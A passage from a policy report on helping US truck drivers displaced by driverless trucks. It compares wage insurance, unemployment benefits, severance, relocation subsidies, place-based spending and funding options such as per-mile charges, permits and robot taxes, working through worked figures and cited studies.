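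Trucking could have this problem even with a small national scheme. If several carriers in one area lay off drivers, the operator of a nearby transfer hub will know that many applicants over 50 qualify. Suppose the operator cuts its offer from $45,000 to $43,000. A driver who used to earn $52,000 loses another $4,000 in pay over two years, but his insurance payments over that time rise from $7,000 to $9,000, so taxpayers cover half of the cut. The $10,000 cap on payments limits this, because a driver whose pay has already fallen by more than $10,000 a year would get no extra insurance money if it fell further.

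Minimum wages also set a floor on employees' pay, but they don't cover contractors. TAA let people who became self-employed collect wage insurance, with the state estimating their hourly pay. The same rule would help a laid-off driver who could find only contract work at a hub, but it would also make it easier for hub operators to fill the kind of badly paid contract jobs that Viscelli found at ports.

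### Unemployment benefits, severance, early retirement and universal income

Unemployment insurance pays a share of old wages, often about half, up to a maximum that each state sets. In July 2019, the highest maximum for a worker without dependents was $795 a week in Massachusetts and the lowest was $240 in Arizona, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021). At half pay, a driver who earned $60,000 a year would get about $577 a week, or $15,000 over 26 weeks. In Arizona, which is on one of the first long driverless routes, the maximum would have limited him to $6,240. Low maximums hurt well-paid drivers most, and the payments end when a driver takes a full-time job, even if it pays much less.

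Many unemployed people don't receive unemployment insurance. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment.

Severance pay comes from the employer, and federal law doesn't require it. Like the railway payments, it rewards long service with one company. If a carrier paid two weeks' wages for each year of service, a driver on $60,000 would get about $6,500 after 2.8 years, the truckload average, and $18,200 after 7.9 years, the less-than-truckload average. Drivers keep the money even if they find work the next day, so it doesn't discourage them from looking. But a carrier that fails because rivals have automated may have no money left for severance.

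A bridge to retirement supports older workers until their pension starts. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) once included a small one. Under the 2002 and 2009 rules, people within two years of a pension or Social Security could draw income support without enrolling in training, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development. This support and ordinary unemployment benefits together lasted about a year. Congress dropped this exception to the training requirement in 2011.

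Supporting older drivers until they can claim Social Security would be expensive. At $30,000 a year, income support for a 60-year-old costs $60,000 if it lasts until he can claim reduced benefits at 62, and $210,000 if it lasts until he can claim full benefits at 67. That could be worthwhile for a driver in poor health who is unlikely to be hired again. For a driver who could work, wage insurance costs far less, and he also earns a wage. Income support that stopped whenever he took a job would also discourage him from looking for one.

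A universal income of $1,000 a month for every adult would give $12,000 a year to the driver whose pay fell by $18,000. That is more than wage insurance would give him in total, and the payments would continue after the second year. But paying about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits. Paying the $10,000 wage insurance maximum to each of the 11,000 drivers laid off in the federal model's worst year would cost $110 million.

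The table compares the options for a driver who earned $60,000, using the same assumptions.

| Support | Amount | How long | After finding a job | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance under TAA's last rules | Half the pay gap, up to $10,000 in total | Up to two years | Starts | Over-50s who take a modest pay cut |
| Unemployment insurance | $240 to $577 a week | Usually 26 weeks or less | Stops | Lower earners, and people in states with high maximums |
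| Severance | $6,500 to $18,200 | Paid once | Driver keeps it | Well-paid employees with long service |
| Retirement bridge | $30,000 a year | Until the pension starts | Usually stops | People in their sixties who stop working |
| Universal income | $12,000 a year | For life | Continues | People with low incomes, whatever the cause |

Of these policies, only severance and universal income would do much for a 40-year-old driver who quickly finds a job at $42,000. He is too young for wage insurance or a bridge to retirement, and would be out of work too briefly to draw much in unemployment benefits. The age limit on wage insurance made some sense in a programme where younger people were expected to retrain, but it would exclude many of the drivers most exposed to layoffs. Extending wage insurance to them seems reasonable, though there is no American evidence on how they would respond.

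### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Several recent plans would offer wage insurance to people who lose work to AI. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines it with longer unemployment benefits and retraining. If joblessness became widespread and permanent, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee. That order makes sense because wage insurance works only if there are other jobs to take.

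AI companies have suggested similar steps. OpenAI's April 2026 plan would start wage insurance and cash payments automatically once displacement passed set thresholds, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework also ties stronger measures to greater disruption.

Layoffs of truck drivers alone would probably not reach a national threshold for aid, because laying off 11,000 drivers in a year would affect fewer than one in 10,000 American workers. Drivers would get help only if AI was also displacing many people in other jobs. Layoffs would reach thresholds set for each occupation or region sooner, but those thresholds would still not count jobs that disappear through attrition.

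The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special schemes and would repair unemployment insurance first, because it already covers people who lose jobs for many reasons. Higher maximum benefits would help drivers in states like Arizona. But even a much better version would stop paying on the day a driver accepted a job at $42,000, with most of the loss still to come. Congress could avoid favouring workers displaced by AI by offering wage insurance to everyone who is laid off, but employers would then know that almost any recently laid-off applicant might qualify, and would have more reason to cut their offers.

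## Should help move workers or go to their regions?

Wage insurance helps only drivers who can find a job, and the nearest suitable one may be hundreds of miles away. Groshen and colleagues list geography among the main gaps that slow displaced workers' recovery. Mobility assistance uses public money to help people look for work elsewhere or move for it. The government could instead spend the money on bringing jobs to where they live.

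### Paying people to move

Under TAA, workers who couldn't find a suitable job within commuting distance could claim 90% of the cost of looking further away, up to $1,250. Those who accepted a distant job could claim 90% of their moving costs plus a lump sum of up to $1,250, according to the US Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*. On those terms, a driver whose move from Mississippi to Dallas cost $5,000 could get up to $5,750.

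Very few participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) received money to search for work or move. In fiscal 2021, the last full year before TAA closed to new applicants, 46 of about 21,300 participants received job-search money and 66 received a relocation allowance. If laid-off drivers received relocation allowances at the same rate, about 34 of the 11,000 laid off in the federal model's worst year would get one.

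The rules may be partly to blame. The 2011 and 2015 versions let states choose not to offer the allowances. Under the 2002 version, workers had to apply for job-search money before they started searching, according to the guide *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Alternative Trade Adjustment Assistance (ATAA)*. A driver who heard about a job in Texas on Thursday and drove there for an interview on Friday could have lost the claim. A Labor Department rule made the allowances easier to get from September 2020. The 2021 figures cover the following year, but the pandemic may have discouraged people from moving then.

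### What subsidised moves did in Germany

The evidence from Germany is better. In the mid-2000s, its employment offices paid up to €4,500 in moving costs for unemployed people whose new jobs would otherwise mean commuting more than two and a half hours a day. People who kept their homes and stayed near the job during the week could instead get up to €260 a month for six months towards a second home. Fewer than 1% of people entering unemployment used either option.

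Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2015), in *The Return to Labor Market Mobility*, compared 538 men who received the relocation subsidy with 29,859 who didn't. All of them lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 and found work within two years. Men who move may be more determined than those who stay, so the researchers used differences in how much local employment offices spent on mobility programmes. Job seekers were more likely to hear about the subsidy and get it if their local office spent more. After allowing for local economic conditions, the researchers treated those differences in spending as a matter of chance.

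By this method, moving with the subsidy raised a man's first wage by 25% and his average wage over the next two years by 16%. It also made him 24 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end of those two years. Movers ranked higher among earners in their new region than similar men did at home, so the gain came from better jobs as well as higher local wages. The subsidy cost an average of €1,177 a person, compared with €6,420 for vocational training.

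The same researchers later found that promoting mobility programmes can leave job seekers worse off. Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2022), in *The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility*, compared job seekers on either side of the borders between employment office districts. Where offices promoted the programmes more heavily, people applied for more distant jobs but fewer jobs overall. Doubling the intensity of promotion in an average district, from 5% to 10%, reduced employment and earnings by 3.2% to 5.4% over two years. Most of the harm was to people who were unlikely to move but had spent time looking for distant jobs. Their caseworkers also referred them to fewer vacancies.

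Both findings could be right, because many more people change how they search than move. If 1% of job seekers gain 25% each, the average gain across all job seekers is 0.25%, far less than the losses in the second study.

But the 2022 paper also casts doubt on the method behind the 25%. An office that promotes mobility changes how everyone in its district looks for work, including people who never receive a subsidy, so the first study may have attributed some of those changes to moving. In a simpler comparison that adjusted for age, education and work history, movers also had higher wages and steadier jobs, but no clear gain in long-term employment. Moving probably helps the people who choose it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

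Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Caliendo and colleagues cite a Kentucky programme that paid welfare recipients up to $900 to take a full-time job at least ten miles away. The programme seems to have raised their employment and earnings. In Sweden, changing the size of moving grants had no detectable effect on how many people moved.

The German results support paying moving costs for any truck driver who has a distant job offer, but not urging every laid-off driver to search nationwide. Caseworkers could ask early whether a driver would move, and focus on local vacancies for those who wouldn't.

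### Why people stay

According to *How place-based policies can help American workers thrive* (Bartik 2024), the average person would need to be offered more than a year's income to move to a different city. For a driver earning $57,000 a year, TAA's lump sum was about 2% of annual pay.

Owning a house can be a bigger obstacle to moving than the cost of a removal van. Suppose a driver owes $150,000 on a house that was worth $160,000 until layoffs at local carriers cut its value to $140,000. If selling costs 6%, the driver would raise $131,600 and still owe the bank $18,400. Homes in places losing jobs also tend to be cheaper than those in places gaining them, so the driver's next home will probably cost more.

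Moving also affects the rest of the family. If the driver's partner earns $35,000 a year and takes six months to find a new job, the household loses another $17,500. Children change schools, and grandparents who looked after them for free stay behind. Few displaced truck drivers would resemble the German movers, who were less likely than other job seekers to be married or have children and more likely to have a university degree (28% compared with 7%).

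### Are long-haul drivers different?

Many long-haul drivers work far from home. A driver in rural Mississippi can work for an Arkansas carrier and haul freight out of Texas, because the job doesn't start at the same yard every morning. If that driver loses the Texas freight, he or she may be able to join another carrier without moving, as long as carriers still need drivers on other routes.

A driver doing local work, such as moving trailers between a transfer hub and Dallas warehouses, has to live within reach of the hub. Some drivers chose long-haul work precisely because it let them keep a house in a cheap rural area with few other good jobs, so drivers' past willingness to travel is a poor guide to whether they would relocate.

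The German subsidy for a second home might suit these drivers better than a moving allowance, since they are used to spending the week away. But the subsidy lasts only six months, and the driver would still have to pay rent after that. If a hub job pays $50,000 and the best job near home pays $38,000, a room at $600 a month would take $7,200 of the $12,000 difference each year, before the cost of driving home at weekends. The driver would also give up the main attraction of local work, sleeping at home.

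A driver who sells the house and moves the whole family to a hub could find that the job lasts three years, because Aurora already bypasses hubs to deliver straight to some customers' yards. Moving to the same city for a job as a diesel mechanic would be safer.

### Bringing jobs to the region

Place-based policies direct money to particular areas. They include subsidies for hiring residents, tax breaks for employers, public investment in roads or training, and regional funds that combine several of these.

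Bartik argues that helping people leave does nothing for those who stay and can harm them. Younger and better-educated people are the most likely to leave. When people leave, shops and builders lose customers, and if 5% of the population goes, about 5% of local jobs eventually disappear.

New jobs help residents more in places where more of them are out of work. In slides published by IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University, Bartik estimates that 34 of every 100 new jobs in a distressed area raise the local employment rate, compared with 15 in an average area and 4 in a booming one. Most of the remaining jobs go to people who move in. The Upjohn Institute's *Job-creation incentives work best where unemployment is high* gives higher figures but shows the same pattern, with about half the jobs going to residents where unemployment is 10% and a fifth where it is 4%.

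The cost also depends on how the government creates the jobs. The table shows Bartik's cost per job divided by the share of jobs that raise local employment, assuming the share is the same for every method.

| Method | Cost per job | Cost per extra resident in work, distressed area | Cost per extra resident in work, average area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to businesses | $38,000 | $112,000 | $253,000 |
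| Training designed for an employer | $40,000 | $118,000 | $267,000 |
| Infrastructure | $75,000 | $221,000 | $500,000 |
| Business tax breaks | $212,000 | $624,000 | $1.4 million |

These sums are large compared with the $80,000 that a typical displaced worker loses, and the resident who gets the job may never have driven a truck. Regional spending is therefore an expensive way to compensate drivers, but it looks better as a way to help the whole area. Bartik cites a study which found that each job created in the most distressed 40% of local labour markets raised residents' lifetime earnings by more than $250,000 in today's money. That gain is over three times the cost of creating a job through infrastructure, but only slightly more than the cost of creating one through a tax break.

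Some past programmes support this. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that brought electricity to a poor region from the 1930s, created an estimated 250,000 manufacturing jobs. Highways built by the Appalachian Regional Commission raised employment in remote counties by 5% and income per head by 1%. In the 1990s, Empowerment Zones combined subsidies for hiring residents with $100 million in grants for each zone, and cost about $70,000 per extra job opportunity. These are among the best results on record, and a region that already has electricity and an interstate may gain much less from more construction.

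State and local business incentives cost almost $50 billion a year and aren't targeted at distressed areas, according to *Using Place-Based Jobs Policies to Help Distressed Communities* (Bartik, 2020). Bartik later estimated that states consider distress at all in less than 15% of their spending on economic development.

In *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people* (Equitable Growth, 2025), Bartik proposes flexible grants based on the share of a community's 25- to 54-year-olds who have jobs. This would favour much of rural Mississippi, but not Nebraska, Iowa or North Dakota, which rely heavily on trucking and usually have high employment rates. It would also miss a county where every laid-off driver found a lower-paid job, because the employment rate would not change. Adding a measure of lost earnings would capture those losses.

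### Europe's experience with coal regions

The European Union has spent heavily on regions that are losing one industry. The European Court of Auditors found that EU spending on coal regions between 2014 and 2020 had done little to create jobs (*EU support to coal regions*, 2022). The Just Transition Fund, set up to help regions give up fossil fuels, was supposed to do better.

It is hard to tell how many former miners have found work through the fund, because the European Commission doesn't know which companies benefit from it. When the news site Context asked for a list of projects, the Commission replied that it didn't have one. By then the fund had allocated more than €11 billion of its €26.7 billion.

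The fund was also under pressure to spend quickly. In *European Commission must ensure effective implementation of Just Transition Fund*, Seynaeve reports a Court of Auditors official's warning that governments in a hurry "spend on what is the easiest". A fund for trucking regions could avoid some of this by starting before the layoffs and requiring employers to report whether the people they hire used to drive for a living.

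### Who benefits from each approach

Help with moving is worth most to a young driver who rents and has no children, because she can leave when her lease ends and has decades to benefit from higher pay. A 48-year-old with a mortgage, a working partner and an elderly parent may get nothing from the same programme, and his house may lose more value as younger neighbours move away.

Regional spending can help a displaced driver, but others often benefit first. New jobs raise demand for housing, so landowners and landlords gain whether or not they hire anyone, and tenants may pay higher rent. Bartik (1991), in *Who Benefits from State and Local Economic Development Policies?*, found that disadvantaged groups gained more in earnings than property owners gained from rising values. This finding is reassuring about residents as a group, but an employer may still prefer a 30-year-old newcomer to a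 former driver.

New jobs in a region could also help drivers who own houses there by raising house prices. If the house in the earlier example rose in value by 10%, to $154,000, the debt left after selling it would fall from $18,400 to about $5,200. Regional spending can therefore make it easier for drivers to leave as well as to stay.

### A town that depends on a truck stop

In the earlier example of a town where 200 drivers stop each night, losing a fifth of them cuts sales by about $440,000 a year, not counting fuel. If the truck stop employs one person for every $80,000 of sales, five or six people lose their jobs. That loss is serious for a small town but far too small for the administrators of a regional fund to notice.

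The best kind of help depends on how close the town is to other jobs. The Liberal Patriot's *Neighborhoods Are Not Local Labor Markets* distinguishes a neighbourhood from the wider area people commute within, which may cover several rural counties. If a hospital or factory is 30 miles away, the cook may need a reliable car, child care that opens early and a short course more than a new employer in town. This help costs much less than attracting a business, and she can keep her home.

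An isolated town has fewer choices. It could try to attract a transfer hub or a repair yard, since it has highway access, large parking areas and perhaps some diesel mechanics. But other towns along the same interstate can offer the same things, and the operator will choose mainly based on where the freight is. Suppose the town gives a $2 million tax break to a hub with 30 jobs, or about $67,000 a job. If 20 of those jobs would have come anyway, the tax break cost $200,000 for each of the 10 jobs it added.

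Some rural places can find another source of income. Crosby-Ironton in Minnesota, which has lakes and hills, built mountain-bike trails to attract visitors and remote workers. A desert town whose main advantage is being a day's drive from Los Angeles probably can't do the same. If it has no other large employer within commuting distance, helping its workers move is likely to do more for them than a subsidised business park, and the people who stay will need some support with their shrinking public services.

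## Who should fund the help, and who would end up paying?

Paying 20,000 displaced drivers $100,000 each would cost $2 billion. Groshen and colleagues estimated an average loss of about $80,000, or $120,000 in a recession, so a $100,000 payment falls between the two. A government could raise the money from taxpayers, employers, drivers' pay, driverless trucks or automation in general, but whoever pays first may pass the cost on through higher prices or lower wages.

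The table shows what it would take to raise $100 million a year from each source. It assumes 400,000 long-haul drivers earning $57,000 each, and 10,000 driverless trucks that each cover 200,000 miles a year.

| Source | Rate that raises $100 million a year | Who would probably bear most of it |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | 30 cents per resident | Higher earners, who pay most of the income tax |
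| Severance | $5,000 for each of 20,000 laid-off drivers | Carriers that lay people off |
| Levy on long-haul drivers' pay | 0.44%, or $250 per driver | Drivers |
| Charge on driverless miles | 5 cents a mile | Developers and carriers at first, shoppers later |
| Charge on every vehicle | 0.003 cents a mile | Motorists |
| Tax on equipment and software | 0.005% of what companies spend on them | Investors, workers and customers in every industry |

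### Taxpayers, employers and drivers

General taxation is the easiest way to get money to drivers on time, because the revenue doesn't depend on how many driverless trucks are running. It also suits a technology whose savings may eventually reach almost every household. But as long as Aurora has few rivals, taxpayers would cover drivers' losses while its shareholders kept much of the gain. Congress could also fail to provide the money, as it did for airline staff after 1978, unless it made the payments a legal entitlement like Social Security.

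Severance puts the cost on the carrier that lays off the driver, but many carriers couldn't afford much. At a 1% margin, a truckload carrier with 100 trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year, at the industry's average cost of $2.34 a mile, makes about $234,000 a year. Paying $100,000 each to 20 laid-off drivers would use up more than eight years of profit. If Aurora won that carrier's customers and hauled the freight itself, it would owe nothing, because it had no drivers to lay off. Carriers could also avoid severance by not replacing people who leave, or by using contractors. Drivers would probably bear some of the cost, since an employer that expects to owe severance has a reason to offer lower pay.

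A payroll levy has the same problem to a greater degree. Employers tend to recover payroll taxes over time by holding down wages, so drivers would largely be paying for their own insurance. The International Transport Forum points out that payroll taxes also encourage automation by putting businesses with many employees at a disadvantage. Revenue would shrink as more drivers needed help. If half of the long-haul jobs disappeared, the 0.44% levy would raise only $50 million a year. Charging higher rates to employers whose former staff claim more, as American unemployment insurance does, would not reach a carrier that had replaced all its drivers, because it would have no payroll left to tax.

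### A charge on driverless miles

A per-mile charge takes money from the trucks that replace drivers, so its revenue grows with automation. At 5 cents a mile, the fleet in the table would raise:

10,000 trucks × 200,000 miles × $0.05 = $100 million a year

Raising the $2 billion for 20,000 drivers would take 20 years. If the fund paid people only as the money came in, a driver laid off at 48 could be 68 before the last payment arrived. If attrition left only 5,000 drivers to compensate, the cost would fall to $500 million, or five years of revenue. The number of claims may be closer to 5,000 than to 20,000. On the earlier estimate, 10,000 driverless trucks would do the work of about 18,000 people, so 20,000 claims would mean that attrition had absorbed none of the job cuts.

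A higher charge would raise the money sooner, as long as it didn't keep too many trucks off the road.

| Charge per mile | Share of Aurora's 85-cent subscription | Revenue a year | Years to pay 20,000 drivers | Years to pay 5,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1% | $20 million | 100 | 25 |
| 5 cents | 6% | $100 million | 20 | 5 |
| 10 cents | 12% | $200 million | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 cents | 24% | $400 million | 5 | 1.25 |

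A charge of 5 cents a mile would add $10,000 a year to a subscription bill of $170,000 per truck. That is more than a quarter of the 18 cents a mile that a carrier saves by replacing a driver with the subscription. A 20-cent charge would eliminate the saving on drivers unless Aurora cut its price, though a carrier might still gain from running its trucks more.

Who bears the charge depends on competition. As long as human-driven trucks set freight rates, a carrier with driverless trucks can't add 5 cents to its prices without losing customers. A carrier that would have paid Aurora 85 cents a mile will now pay only 80, and Aurora has to accept that or lose the sale. Later, if several developers compete and driverless trucks carry most of the freight on a route, prices will be close to costs. Developers and carriers will then have little profit to absorb the charge, so shippers and shoppers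 will pay most of it. Drivers who compete with driverless trucks would gain slightly at either stage, because the charge makes those trucks more expensive.

The bigger difficulty is that the money would come in too late. In the earlier scenario, the driverless fleet triples every year from 200 trucks at the end of 2026. A 5-cent charge that began in 2027 would have raised about $160 million by the end of 2030. In 2031, the first year in which job cuts exceed departures, carriers would lay off about 19,000 drivers. Compensating them would cost $1.9 billion, but the fund would have collected less than $500 million by the end of that year.

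The Treasury could lend the fund the remaining $1.45 billion or so. The fleet would have reached 48,600 trucks by then, enough to bring in $486 million a year. If the fleet stopped growing, the fund could repay the loan in about three years, ignoring interest. The fund would have to borrow more to pay the next group of drivers if the fleet kept growing quickly. Taxpayers would also risk losing money if a serious safety problem took the trucks off the road before the fund repaid the loan.

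A tax on developers' profits would bring in revenue even later, because Aurora is still losing money and companies can usually deduct past losses from later profits. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds a similar delay in a model of the whole economy. When one company controls the supply of AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces. Until AI becomes more productive, a profit tax alone can't maintain those workers' living standards, so the government also has to tax people whose pay rises because of AI, such as the engineers who build it. The model understates how hard this would be, because it assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work.

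### The International Transport Forum's permit plan

The Forum's 2017 plan would use permits to raise money from the main beneficiaries and to control how fast driverless trucks spread. A freight company would have to buy permits, each allowing a truck to drive itself for, say, 10,000 kilometres a year. A truck that covers 200,000 miles a year would need 33 of them. A price of about $311 per permit would equal 5 cents a mile.

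The government would then fix either the price or the number of permits. It could base the price on an estimate of the harm that each driverless kilometre does to drivers, or of how much the company saves by not employing a driver. The closer the price comes to that saving, the fewer companies will switch to driverless trucks. To fix the number, the government would auction a limited supply of permits each year and let companies trade them. It wouldn't need to estimate the harm or the savings, and it could release more permits as drivers retired.

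A limit on permits could leave the fund short of money early on. If the government allowed 23,000 extra trucks a year, about as many as drivers leaving the job could offset on the earlier figures, developers wouldn't come close to the limit in 2027. Permits would be almost free, and the fund would save nothing for later layoffs. Once companies wanted more trucks than the limit allowed, they would bid the price up towards the full saving from going driverless. The public would then collect most of the gain, but shoppers would get little of it through lower prices, because human-driven trucks would still set the freight rate. If the government gave the permits away instead, the gain would go to whoever received them.

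The permit money would pay for job-search help, training, moving allowances and income support for displaced drivers, on top of ordinary benefits. The Forum also suggested adding a small per-kilometre charge for all road users to fuel taxes or tolls, because everyone would benefit from safer roads. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent a mile would raise $330 million a year and cost someone who drives 12,000 miles $1.20. This charge would largely solve the timing problem because it would bring in money from the first day, but motorists would be paying for a safety benefit before anyone has proved that driverless trucks provide it.

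A temporary advisory board of unions, freight companies, truck makers and government would recommend changes to the price or number of permits, perhaps every year, and advise on what support drivers needed. If permits sold for high prices, the fund could help more people, and the government could release more permits the next year. In the United States, a board like this could easily neglect truckload drivers and owner-operators, because unions represent few of them. The Forum worried that people with an interest in the system would try to keep it going after the transition had ended.

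The Forum would have preferred better support for all workers, but it doubted that governments could introduce this quickly enough.

### The theory of taxing automation

Economists usually advise against taxing the machines that businesses use, because such a tax makes production less efficient and a government can redistribute income in other ways. There are exceptions in several models, mostly for low or temporary taxes.

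Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before they start their careers and can't switch later. The government knows what people earn but not which kind of work they do, so it can't send money only to routine workers. If it gives more to everyone on a low income, some well-paid people will work fewer hours to qualify. A tax on robots avoids some of this by narrowing the pay gap between the two groups.

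In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best tax on robots is 7% of the purchase price in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and nothing after that. By then, everyone who chose an occupation before the change has retired, and younger people have had a chance to prepare. A 7% tax on Aurora's subscription would be about 6 cents a mile. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. Guerreiro and colleagues found no need for that, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

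Their argument is weaker for truck drivers than for routine workers in general, because the government can often tell who has driven a truck for a living. If it can find displaced drivers and pay them directly, it has less need to support their wages by making the trucks more expensive. The argument is stronger for owner-operators and others whom a compensation programme would miss.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) makes fewer assumptions about how robots work and bases its estimate on evidence of how robots changed pay at different income levels. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), the published version recommends a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. On Aurora's subscription, that would be 1 to 3 cents a mile. An earlier draft gave 3.78% to 6.42%, so the result is sensitive to the details. The best rate could fall as robots spread, because each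 additional robot may do less to increase inequality. The evidence comes mainly from industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, which may be a poor guide to trucks.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued that American taxes already encourage companies to automate. They estimated that labour was taxed at 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) attributes much of the fall to rules that let companies deduct a large part of an investment's cost immediately rather than over its working life.

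The best rates in their model are about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and at those rates there would be no reason to tax automation as well. If Congress left the existing rates alone, a 10.15% automation tax would raise employment by 1.14%, mainly by discouraging machines that replace people but save very little money. At current prices, driverless trucks would still be cheaper than drivers under this tax. An 85-cent-a-mile subscription would rise to about 94 cents, compared with $1.03 for a driver.

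The tax bias is clear in trucking, where a carrier pays Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65% on an employee's wages, or about 6 cents a mile, but pays neither on a subscription. A charge of 5 cents a mile would roughly cancel that advantage. But those taxes also help pay for drivers' pensions and health care in old age, which trucks don't need. The rules on deducting investments matter less to a carrier that subscribes, because it can deduct subscription fees in the year it pays them, as it does wages.

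Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook what people go on to produce after a machine takes over their old task. That objection is fair for a young driver who soon finds similar pay elsewhere, but less so for one who earns less for the next ten years. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, opposed a related MIT proposal, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Workers can also bear part of a tax on their employer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that 35% of the corporate tax burden falls on workers.

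### Do companies automate too much?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition can make companies automate so much that they reduce their own profits. Displaced workers have less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry. Each company keeps all of the savings from its own automation but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales.

For example, AI might do a $100 task for $30, saving the company $70. If the displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income, and people spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses:

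$100 × (1 − 0.30) × 0.5 = $35 in sales

With ten identical companies, a company loses $3.50 for each task it automates, and its rivals together lose $31.50. A tax of $31.50 on each automated task would make the company take the whole loss into account. On these numbers, companies in a market with very many competitors would automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

A tax on profits wouldn't change companies' decisions about whether to automate. If automating a task earns a company an extra $10 and the tax rate is 25%, the company still keeps $7.50. A profit tax is therefore useful for raising money without discouraging automation, but not for slowing it. Severance reduces automation in the model because it makes layoffs more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend, but it fully solves the problem only if it replaces all their lost income.

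The effect would be tiny in trucking alone, because drivers spend little of their pay on freight. If freight accounts for 3% of their spending and displaced drivers lose 15% of their $57,000 pay, the industry would lose about $260 in sales per displaced driver each year, or about a quarter of a cent for each mile a typical truck covers. Counting lost sales in every industry would raise the figure to nearly 8 cents, but a full count would also subtract the extra spending by people who gain from cheaper freight.

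The model covers one industry of identical companies over a single period. In its basic form, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks but usually remains if owners spend some of their profits there, or if wages fall as companies automate. The problem gets worse if AI also produces more than the workers it replaces. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the result would reverse, and governments should subsidise automation instead. The model predicts that mass layoffs could come with falling profits, but layoffs so far have been too small and slow to test this.

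### Defining a robot and moving freight across borders

A general automation tax would need a rule for deciding which machines replace people. A warehouse conveyor, a self-checkout till and an accounting program all replace people to some extent, and companies would try to describe taxable machines as something else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how much a company has automated. But tax authorities would still find it hard to tell whether a company that bought software and employed fewer people had automated jobs or lost customers.

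Driverless miles are much easier to count, because the truck's system records where the truck drove and whether the system was in control. Carriers wouldn't put a passenger in the cab to avoid a charge of $10,000 a year, since the passenger's wages would cost far more. But if a truck drove itself while its driver slept in the bunk, it could replace one member of a two-person team and the carrier would owe nothing. Longer trailers and better route planning, which also reduce the number of drivers a carrier needs, would be exempt.

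An automation tax in one country could push companies to automate elsewhere. This is a bigger risk for office work than for trucking, because freight going from Dallas to Houston has to be hauled in Texas. A charge based on where a truck drives would apply no matter where its owner was registered. Even a single state could levy a small one. If New Mexico alone charged 5 cents a mile, a truck crossing the state on Interstate 10 would owe about $8, too little to justify a detour. A much higher charge could shift freight to railways or back to human drivers.

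Borders matter more in Europe, where one trip can cross several countries. A government could issue very few permits to keep foreign hauliers out, so the International Transport Forum suggested that European Union countries might set the price of permits, within agreed limits, instead of the number. Each country would keep its own revenue, so Germany could collect money from driverless trucks on its motorways while Poland paid to support the drivers who used to haul the same freight. A shared fund would be fairer to countries whose drivers work mainly abroad.

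### Levies proposed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, a staff report from Senator Bernie Sanders recommended a robot tax on large companies, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. AI companies have also accepted that they may have to pay more. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies in particular. They also quote a 2026 OpenAI proposal for higher taxes on corporate income, large capital gains or the returns from AI. Such a broad tax could apply to Aurora once it made a profit, but truck drivers would compete with other displaced workers for the money.

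The per-mile and annual charges that lawmakers are considering would pay for roads. A House highway bill would create an annual federal fee for electric cars, set at $130 in the version described by Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee for electric vehicles* (2026). The fee was still a proposal on November 12. Heavy freight trucks would be exempt, according to Overdrive's *Trucking fleets exempt from proposed EV fee*.

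A Vermont bill (Vermont Legislature, 2026) would charge some vehicles by the mile and put the money into the state's transport fund. Citizen Portal reports a rate of 1.4 cents a mile, which would raise $28 million a year from the 10,000 trucks in the example. California's AB 1421 would require state officials to recommend a road charge by January 1, 2027, according to the California Farm Bureau's *AB 1421 Road Usage Charge Study and Report*. The bureau is watching the bill because a charge could affect rural drivers and the cost of moving goods.

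The main argument for these charges is that electric vehicles pay no fuel tax. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* extends this argument to driverless electric taxis, which also avoid parking fees. It doesn't apply to driverless diesel trucks, because a truck that gets 7 miles a gallon already pays about 3.5 cents a mile in federal fuel tax, whether or not it has a driver. An extra charge on driverless diesel trucks would have to be justified by the harm to drivers or the gains to developers. States that already count miles for a road charge could collect the extra charge cheaply, but they might not be allowed to give the money to drivers. California's constitution, for example, reserves fuel taxes and vehicle fees largely for transport.

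## What does slowing driverless trucks cost, and whom does it protect?

Governments can also protect drivers by keeping driverless trucks off the road. Drivers don't have to apply for this protection or prove why they lost work. But shippers and shoppers go without cheaper freight, developers lose sales, and more people may die in crashes if the trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers.

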